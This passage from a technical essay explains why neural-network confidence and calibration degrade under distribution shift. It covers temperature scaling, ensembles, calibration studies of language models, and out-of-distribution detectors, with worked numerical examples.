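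Only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of 13.5 and 10 also give 97%, and so do −6.5 and −10. A network can therefore produce the same confidence when it has little evidence for either category as when it has plenty for both. Softmax also divides 100% among the categories the classifier has, whatever is in the image. For the same reason, probabilities that had to add up to one would not have helped MYCIN with an organism outside its list.

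Training should still encourage calibration. It usually minimises a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability the network gave the correct category. The penalty is 0.03 if the network puts 97% on the right category and about 3.5 if it puts 97% on the wrong one. Averaged over new cases, the penalty is lowest when the network gives the true probabilities.

Guo and colleagues found that large networks nevertheless ended up overconfident. Their explanation was that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly, after which the penalty on those images can fall further only if confidence rises. Training therefore pushes confidence towards 100% even though the network still makes mistakes on new images. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.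 The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose, so the network was becoming more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues also linked miscalibration to greater depth and width and to weaker limits on the size of the weights, though they did not claim to have shown that these caused it.

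Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the score of 3.5 becomes 1.75 and the confidence drops from 97% to 85%. With *T* = 0.5, the confidence rises to 99.9%. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a validation set of labelled cases that the network did not train on, and they don't change the network's weights. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, point out that this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best.

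Dividing every score by the same number leaves the highest score highest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. With two categories, the order of the cases by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling can't improve discrimination. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number often calibrated networks better than more elaborate methods did. They also stated the condition that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

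### Why the tuning need not carry over

Without that condition, there is a short argument that tuning offers no protection:

1. Calibration is a property of a model together with a distribution of cases, because the probability in its definition runs over those cases.
2. Tuning chooses a temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on a sample from one distribution.
3. Nothing in the tuning depends on how often the model is right on any other distribution.
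4. So good calibration after tuning is no assurance of good calibration on another distribution.

To see why the first premise is true, suppose a classifier gives 95% confidence to its answers on 800 X-rays and gets 760 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. At a clinic whose patients all resemble the 40 it got wrong, the same classifier, with the same weights and temperature, still reports 95%, but every answer is wrong. At a clinic whose patients all resemble the other 760, every answer is right and 95% is slightly too low. No single temperature suits both clinics, and a developer who has only the original 800 images can't tell which clinic will buy the software. The hospitals with identical copies of MYCIN were in the same position as these clinics.

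Here is a less extreme case than those clinics. On 1,000 images from its old scanner, a hospital's classifier gives 95% confidence to 800 and gets 760 right, and gives 70% confidence to 200 and gets 140 right. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 90%, and its ECE is 0. On 1,000 images from the new scanner, it gives 95% confidence to 780 and gets 500 right, and gives 70% confidence to 220 and gets 100 right. Its accuracy has fallen to 60%, but its average confidence has fallen only to 89.5%, and its ECE is now 0.295.

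Anyone monitoring the confidence would see twenty more images than usual at the lower level, which could easily be chance. But errors at 95% confidence have risen from 40 to 280. The confidence still helps a little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since 64% of the answers at the higher level are right and 45% of those at the lower one. A radiologist who checked the least confident cases first would still find errors faster than by checking at random, but wouldn't know how many remained.

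Accuracy also depends on the distribution, unsurprisingly, but the dependence is a particular problem for confidence because of how people use it. They can't measure accuracy on new cases until somebody supplies the right answers, so in the meantime they use confidence to judge whether accuracy has dropped. If confidence is reliable only while the cases stay the same, it becomes unreliable when the cases change, which is when people need it.

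Developers can do something about only the third premise. They could fit a new temperature using a few hundred labelled images from the new scanner. They could also tune on data from several hospitals and hope that the next hospital resembles those. Both options require someone to collect data from other distributions.

Calibration may still hold on images from the new scanner, even though there is no assurance that it will. If those images are harder to classify and the classifier's confidence drops by the right amount, the classifier stays calibrated. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

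Calibration can fail even on identical images, because a distribution includes the right answers as well as the inputs. Dogah fitted temperatures for three image classifiers in the usual way, with one correct label per image, and then scored them against about 50 people's votes on each test image. The best temperature for the votes was 1.26 to 1.32 times the fitted one. The effect on the Brier score was only 0.002 to 0.003 for these photographs, but averaged 0.079 for ambiguous sentences that people disagreed about more.

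### What happens to confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for one common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the training data.

A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Every ReLU in a network is thus either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so each category's score is a linear function of the input *x* plus a constant:

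*z*ₖ(*x*) = *v*ₖ · *x* + *a*ₖ.

A different pattern gives different values of *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ. The number of units is finite, so the patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides.

Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The point α*x* moves outwards along a straight line. A region without dents is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it can't enter it again. Since there are only finitely many regions to pass through, the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of category *k* over category *j* is

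*z*ₖ(α*x*) − *z*ⱼ(α*x*) = α (*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ).

The last bracket is fixed, while the first term grows in proportion to α. If *v*ₖ · *x* is larger for one category than for all the others, that category's lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The exception is a tie for first place, which requires (*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* = 0 for some pair. Unless the two categories have identical *v*, the directions that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of the space, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of lying in it. The theorem therefore holds for almost every *x*.

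With two categories and a lead of 0.3α, confidence is 57% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 30. A temperature of 3 reduces the lead to 0.1α, so confidence still rises, but more slowly, reaching 95% at α = 30 and 99.99% at about α = 90. Hein and colleagues conclude that no choice of temperature can identify such inputs, and that declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

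A radial basis function network does not behave like this. Each of its scores is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from a set of stored examples. When the input is far from every stored example, all the scores are close to zero, and softmax gives each of *K* categories a probability of about 1/*K*. High confidence far from the data thus comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate, and a different design can avoid it.

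The theorem explains less about scanners than people sometimes suggest. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so nobody can multiply an image by 90, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. An image from a new scanner also differs only slightly from the training data, whereas the theorem concerns inputs far out along a line. The proof doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they also multiply values together and rescale them. The theorem does show that a network's confidence need not fade as inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues could lower confidence on images of noise by adding such images to the training and penalising confidence on them, an approach that belongs with methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

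### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods for estimating a model's confidence when its inputs shift. The networks they tested are now old, but the study shaped much of the later work.

The researchers trained classifiers on handwritten digits, two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, with ten categories, and ImageNet, with a thousand), newsgroup posts, and online advertising records used to predict clicks. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. They rotated and shifted the digits. In the advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones, roughly as happens when new products and websites replace old ones.

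The comparison included plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, and several methods that average over many versions of a network. One of these, dropout, repeats the prediction many times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and averages the results. Another, the ensemble, averages the probabilities from ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions reached or exceeded, in brackets.

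| Altered data | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Advertisements | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.085 (0.116) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, then fell behind the averaging methods. On photographs it was still clearly better than no adjustment, although people often cite the study as proof that temperature scaling fails under shift. A likely reason is that the networks were overconfident with and without distortion, so a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence on every input, corrected in the right direction but not far enough. On the advertising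 data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

Ensembles were the best method overall. This may be because the training data constrain all ten networks to give similar answers on familiar images, but the networks can extrapolate differently on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks are each 95% confident about an X-ray, three that it shows pneumonia and two that it doesn't. The ensemble's probability of pneumonia is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 5, or 59%, so it is much less confident than any single network. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the advantage came from size alone, and found that single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, but still take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

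An ensemble only helps where its members disagree. If a new scanner leads all of them to the same mistake, the average is as confident as its members. In one realistic test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that also included sixty classes they had never seen. Ensembles did best, yet fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 90% confidence were right. Some errors were unavoidable, because a classifier that always answers must be wrong about every sequence from an unseen class, but the ensembles gave many of these wrong answers with high confidence.

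The rankings also depended on the dataset. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single value, beat all the other methods on shifted digits, but the researchers could hardly get it to work on larger datasets.

### Newer vision models are better calibrated

Research up to 2019 suggested that networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that this trend had not continued. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, tended to be better calibrated than the convolutional networks that Guo and Ovadia had tested, and their calibration worsened less under shift. Dogah also cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger training sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration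 on shifted data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older classifiers with current ones that start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge and varied collections of images. As expected, the older classifiers' ECE rose on shifted data. The current ones tended to be underconfident on familiar images, and their ECE was substantially lower on shifted images than on familiar ones.

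*Beyond Overconfidence* offers a simple explanation for this result. Shift still raises confidence relative to accuracy, but current models start out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancel. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with an average confidence of 80%. On shifted images, its accuracy falls to 78% and its confidence to 76%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to two. If a stronger shift lowers accuracy to 60% and confidence to 70%, the gap is ten points again, but the model is now overconfident, which is more dangerous.

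The measured models did better than this invented one, with at most slight overconfidence under the shifts in the study. This is real progress, and it refutes any claim that neural networks must become badly overconfident when their inputs change. A hospital may reasonably prefer a classifier that is underconfident on ordinary images, since it raises more false alarms on those images but fails silently less often on shifted ones. But the explanation implies that a developer who corrects the underconfidence on familiar images would also remove the margin that protected the model under shift.

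Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee the benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under increasing amounts of simulated cloud. At the third level of cloud, one classifier had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted to clear images left it at 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

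### Language models outside their tuning data

Language models face changed inputs constantly, because users ask about anything. On a multiple-choice question, a model's scores for the letters A to D can be turned into a confidence with softmax, as a classifier's can. On open questions, researchers either ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or ask the question several times and count how often the model repeats an answer. Developers then adjust these numbers using one set of questions, and several studies from 2026 tested how well the adjustments work on others. The studies used open models of moderate size, so their error rates don't carry over directly to the strongest models available.

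In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on four models that had been through preference training, which rewards answers that people like and often makes models overconfident. For each model, they fitted one temperature on exam-style questions and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, then measured the model's ECE on exam-style questions with each temperature.

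| Model | No adjustment | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu version) | 0.178 | 0.022 (*T* = 2.18) | 0.251 (*T* = 0.53) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 (*T* = 1.42) | 0.095 (*T* = 0.85) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 (*T* = 1.98) | 0.061 (*T* = 1.48) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 (*T* = 6.44) | 0.274 (*T* = 2.00) |

The Llama model's scores needed to be divided by 2.18, but tuning on Alpaca nearly doubled them. Its ECE was eleven times as high as with the right temperature, and higher than with no tuning. The same thing happened to Vicuna on a smaller scale. For OLMo, however, the temperature from the wrong data worked almost as well as the right one. These mixed results fit the argument above that tuning on one distribution can help, harm or make no difference on another, and that we can't tell which from the tuning data.

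Jin and colleagues propose to adjust the model's weights as well. Their method, CALM, solves two nested problems. The inner one keeps the model accurate on its training data. The outer one chooses a separate scaling and offset for every word in the vocabulary so that the model spreads its probability more widely, which counteracts overconfidence without using correct answers. After training on Alpaca, the models had an ECE on exam questions of 0.105 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna, 0.088 for OLMo and 0.082 for Mistral. All four improved on the unadjusted models, but Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, and OLMo would have done better with the plain temperature from Alpaca.

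These results may also overstate how well the method works. Jin and colleagues chose each model's training settings by the lowest ECE, and the values they list for those settings match the headline results. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, Mistral's average rose to 0.149, with a standard deviation of 0.121, so a developer who trained it once could easily get a much worse model.

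In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed that when they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrower task), its calibration was best early on. Later training added little accuracy but a lot of confidence, which fits the 2017 explanation. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises the final model when its probabilities depart from the copy's. A second penalty uses the early model's internal representation of each question, in which doubtful cases lie near the borders between categories.

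They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. Without the new method, its ECE was 0.065 on ARC-Easy and 0.254 on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. Its accuracy was 93% on ARC-Easy and 72% on CommonsenseQA. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA. Much like the classifier in the invented scanner example, the model lost about 20 points of accuracy but only about two points of average confidence.

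Anchoring the model to its early version cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.125 without loss of accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.093, but accuracy also fell by about two points. Both errors are still large compared with the method's 0.017 on ARC-Easy. On SciQ, another set of science questions, calibration hardly suffered with or without the method, so a new dataset doesn't always harm calibration.

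A model can also learn to state its confidence as a number. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights to state their confidence on maths problems twice, before and after reasoning. During training, the model attempted each problem several times. The first number earned more reward the closer it was to the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second earned more the closer it was to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then tested the second number on new maths problems and on three sets of questions from other fields.

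On maths, the ECE was 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it was 0.093 and 0.025, and on trivia questions it was 0.082 and 0.111. The larger model was therefore almost as well calibrated on science as on maths, which is stronger counter-evidence than anything in the 2019 benchmark. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, both models got only about 5% right and the ECE was 0.296 and 0.399, which implies an average confidence of roughly 35% and 45%. The training had still helped the smaller model, whose ECE on these questions was 0.720 beforehand.

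Calibration didn't guarantee discrimination. On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence matched its accuracy to within about nine points on average, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.585. The larger model's AUROC was 0.731.

Two comparisons in *CALIBER* illustrate the central argument better than its main results. In one, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two numbers. The smaller model was then slightly better calibrated on maths (0.024 against 0.028) but worse on all three other sets, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA. Someone with only the maths results would have picked the wrong model.

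The other comparison uses a simplified version of an earlier method, which asks the model for its confidence only before it reasons. On maths, this gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, and Finlay and colleagues suspected that its confidence was nearly constant. The other results support this. The model's accuracy was 83% on maths, 61% on GPQA, 62% on trivia and 5% on SimpleQA. Subtracting the ECE from the accuracy on maths, and adding it on the other three, gives an average confidence of 80% or 81% on all four. The model had apparently learned its success rate on maths problems and reported that rate on the other benchmarks too. It therefore looked very well calibrated on maths, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.756.

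All of these methods except CALM's outer step need correct answers to tune with. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a method that doesn't. It asks a model each of 400 questions twice and records only whether the two answers agree. It uses half of the questions to learn to predict agreement from the model's internal state after one answer, and the other half to adjust those predictions to the observed rates. In use, the system needs only one answer per question.

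Across nine reasoning models and five datasets, this method, BASC, had an average ECE of 0.083 on questions like those it had learned from, compared with 0.197 for the probabilities the models gave to their own text. Tuning on one maths dataset and testing on the other raised its ECE on maths from 0.046 to 0.095. Doing the same with general questions raised it from 0.119 to 0.157. A simpler version, which only rescales the models' text probabilities, did slightly better than the full method on familiar questions. When it moved between maths datasets, its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the original text probabilities, so tuning on the wrong cases was worse than not tuning, as with Llama and the advertising data. BASC has a mathematical guarantee for questions from the same distribution, but Zollo and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't hold when the distribution changes.

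Changed inputs account for only part of the error on general questions. Zollo and colleagues also measured agreement directly, by sampling 100 more answers to every test question. This method has no tuning that could fail on new inputs, yet its ECE on general questions was still about 0.14. Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

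## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A model's confidence can stay high when its inputs change, so developers sometimes add a separate check called a novelty detector. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and compares the score with a threshold. A hospital could have a radiologist read every X-ray that scores above the threshold, however confident the classifier is.

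Developers usually have no examples of the unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs their system will receive, so they set the detector's threshold using familiar ones, often at the level that accepts 95% of them. Researchers then measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold. They also use AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

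### Four ways to score familiarity

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the largest of its softmax probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this score on two problems, finding a classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs and finding out-of-distribution inputs. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.93 for finding mistakes and 0.95 for telling those photographs from pictures of scenes.

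This score can work even when confidence is far too high. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually got higher confidence. The score worked much less well on unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

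Softmax discards the overall size of a classifier's scores, which is why scores of 3.5 and 0 give the same 97% as 13.5 and 10. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that keeps the size, called the energy:

*E*(*x*) = −ln Σ exp(*z*ₖ).

The two pairs of scores have energies of −3.5 and −13.5. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a detector flags inputs with high energy. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had almost the same confidence, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

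Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from confidence to energy cut the share of images the detector wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two sets. Energy also doesn't solve the problem ReLU networks have far from their training data, because a leading score that grows without limit makes the energy very low.

Another approach uses the network's features, the list of numbers in its last layer before the category scores. The Mahalanobis method averages the training images' features for each category, then measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. If *f* is the new image's features and *μ*꜀ is the average for category *c*, the squared distance is

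min꜀ (*f* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*꜀),

where the matrix Σ describes how features vary within categories. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for more where training images differ little. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula simply expresses each deviation in standard deviations, squares it and adds up the results.

The last score comes from a generative model, which learns what the training images look like rather than how to classify them. It gives each image a density, or likelihood, and the detector flags images with low density. This seems the most direct test of familiarity, and researchers widely expected it to be robust.

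### Why house numbers looked more likely than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested them on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. A detector that flagged low likelihood would therefore have accepted most house numbers more readily than most of the CIFAR-10 images it was meant to accept.

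The same effect appeared with three kinds of generative model and several pairs of datasets. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Averaging five models hardly changed the result. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have similar averages but vary less. For example, if the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its log density at *x* is −*x*²/2 plus a constant. The average over a dataset with mean 0 and variance *s*² is then −*s*²/2 plus the same constant, so a dataset with mean 0 and a smaller variance than the training data will score higher on average.

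They derived a similar, approximate result for a simplified version of one of their models, and it predicted a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's weights. The explanation also fits two other findings. Making photographs greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

A related explanation is that the most likely input need not be a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 1,000 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect it came from a different coin. Each sequence with about 600 heads is less likely, but there are so many of them that one nearly always occurs. A detector could therefore flag inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution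 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

Density may also be the wrong quantity to measure. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image *x* is unfamiliar are

[*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)].

A generative model of the training data estimates only *p*(*x* | familiar). Using this estimate alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar images are equally likely to be any possible image, in which case most of them would look like random noise. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio of *p*(*x* | familiar) to *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) is the principled test and not just a fix.

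The ratio requires a model of unfamiliar images, though, and the results depend heavily on which model is used. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several versions of the ratio on the same two datasets. One had an AUROC of 0.947 on house numbers at normal brightness, but only 0.312 when they were 1.8 times as bright.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

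Low confidence can result from a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) or from uncertainty in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty), and only a lack of data suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the training data include just three patients with a rare fungal infection. Several networks could fit those three cases and still make different predictions about the next one, but more examples would resolve the difference. Uncertainty is aleatoric if, for example, half of all patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia and the other half have a harmless scar that looks identical. A million more X-rays would confirm the 50% rate but wouldn't help diagnose the next patient.

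An ensemble can estimate how much of each is present. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction, and with two categories it runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even chance. The total then splits in two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

The average entropy of the individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between them estimates the epistemic part. In the earlier example of five networks that split three to two over an X-ray, the average prediction of 59% has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Each network's prediction, at 95% confidence, has only 0.29 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.69. If all five had predicted 59%, the total entropy would be the same but none of it would come from disagreement, so confidence alone can't distinguish the two cases.

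Li and colleagues point out that disagreement between models is a flawed sign of novelty, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In their experiment, a classifier with an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. That classifier was a single linear layer, and a large dataset can determine such a layer's weights almost completely. The objection is weaker for more flexible networks, which could fit the same data and still disagree on other inputs.

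### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Developers who use a novelty detector to prevent silent failures assume that unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong answers. This is true of new categories, since a classifier that can only label images as cats or dogs must be wrong about every airplane. But a classifier may still answer correctly when only the appearance of the input changes.

Suppose an X-ray classifier has two uncorrelated features, brightness and cloudiness of the lung, and outputs "pneumonia" whenever cloudiness is above 5. In the training data, brightness averages 10, and cloudiness averages 8 with pneumonia and 2 without. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each category.

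- A new scanner produces an image with brightness 16 and cloudiness 8. Its squared distance from the pneumonia average is 6² = 36, so the detector flags it. The classifier ignores brightness and correctly answers "pneumonia".
- The old scanner produces an image of a patient with early pneumonia, with brightness 10 and cloudiness 2.5. Its squared distance from the healthy average is 0.5² = 0.25, so the detector accepts it. The classifier answers "no pneumonia", which is wrong.

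A detector can identify novel inputs perfectly and still miss most of a classifier's errors. Suppose a hospital takes 900 X-rays on its old scanner and 100 on a new one, and the classifier gets 95% of the old scanner's images right and 90% of the new one's. A detector that flags exactly the 100 new images catches 10 errors and misses 45.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
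| **New scanner, flagged** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Old scanner, accepted** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Total** | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

The detector's AUROC for novelty is 1, but it catches only 10 of the 55 errors, and 90 of its 100 warnings are false alarms. Its AUROC for errors is 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the classifier had got only 20 of the new images right, the same 100 warnings would have caught 80 of 125 errors. So a novelty detector's value depends on how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs, which the detector doesn't measure.

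*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found the same gap in real classifiers. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. The nearest-neighbour score measures distance to the closest training images in feature space, and GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network.

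| Score | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones the classifier got right | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones it got wrong | Right against wrong answers on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it doesn't help find mistakes on familiar images. Softmax confidence detects those mistakes fairly well, but often confuses them with unfamiliar images. A hospital that wants to catch both unfamiliar images and mistakes on familiar ones probably needs both kinds of score.

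### The criticism that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input is unlike the training data. Some use a classifier's outputs to measure how uncertain the choice between known categories is, and others use its features to measure whether those features are unusual. An input from a different source may produce a confident output and ordinary features, so both kinds of detector can miss it. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, so it could confidently label an airplane "cat" if the airplane has a few of the right features.

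In one test, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537. Detection methods can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, which makes classifiers unsure about them even though they come from the training distribution. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

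Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may lack a way to select the useful ones. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

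One remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images during training, as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to assign high energy to a large collection of other images, and the share of unfamiliar test images it accepted fell from 33% to 3%. But Li and colleagues found that a similar method, which trains the network to have low confidence on such images, lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the unfamiliar images in training resembled those in the test.

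The best defence of novelty detectors is that a score can be useful in practice without measuring novelty directly, provided it usually differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a classifier that judged whether recordings of brain activity were normal. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on out-of-distribution recordings. A generative detector distinguished those recordings from familiar ones extremely well, so its warnings could have prevented many errors. Softmax confidence distinguished them badly, but still helped to predict whether the classifier was right, except at very high confidence.

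Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a supposedly unfamiliar category of documents that had been in the training data. Removing those documents from the training data raised the AUROC to 0.911. But a check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this error was common, so it can't explain most of the poor results.

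Li and colleagues make a strong case that a detector fitted only to familiar data is not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar data. Their case against using confidence to prevent silent failures is weaker, because a hospital mainly needs to know whether an answer is wrong, and uncertainty about the category can help show that. Their criticism is most serious for new categories that resemble known ones, where every answer is wrong but the classifier's confidence may still be high.

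### Inputs close to the training data

Detectors are now good at recognising inputs that are very different from the training data. But according to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), standard scores barely distinguish unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data from familiar ones, because both activate the same category-specific features.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially hard test from 655 mislabelled ImageNet images that belong to none of its thousand categories. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that somebody had labelled an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination accepted 64% of the new ones as familiar. With one of the strongest classifiers, the best detector for each dataset accepted 1.2% of plant photographs, 17% of an earlier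 collection of difficult images and 65% of the 655. These images had already fooled human labellers, so detectors should miss fewer of the unfamiliar images in ordinary use.

Models trained to match images with text can do better, because developers can give them names for things outside the known categories. The detector then calculates what share of an image's total similarity to all the names comes from the known ones. When a language model suggested 20 close relatives of every category, the best detector accepted 51% of the new images as known. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names, it accepted only 6%. The model could distinguish most of these images from the known categories, but only if somebody had already thought of what they might show. The programs that searched expert systems for missing rules had a similar limit.

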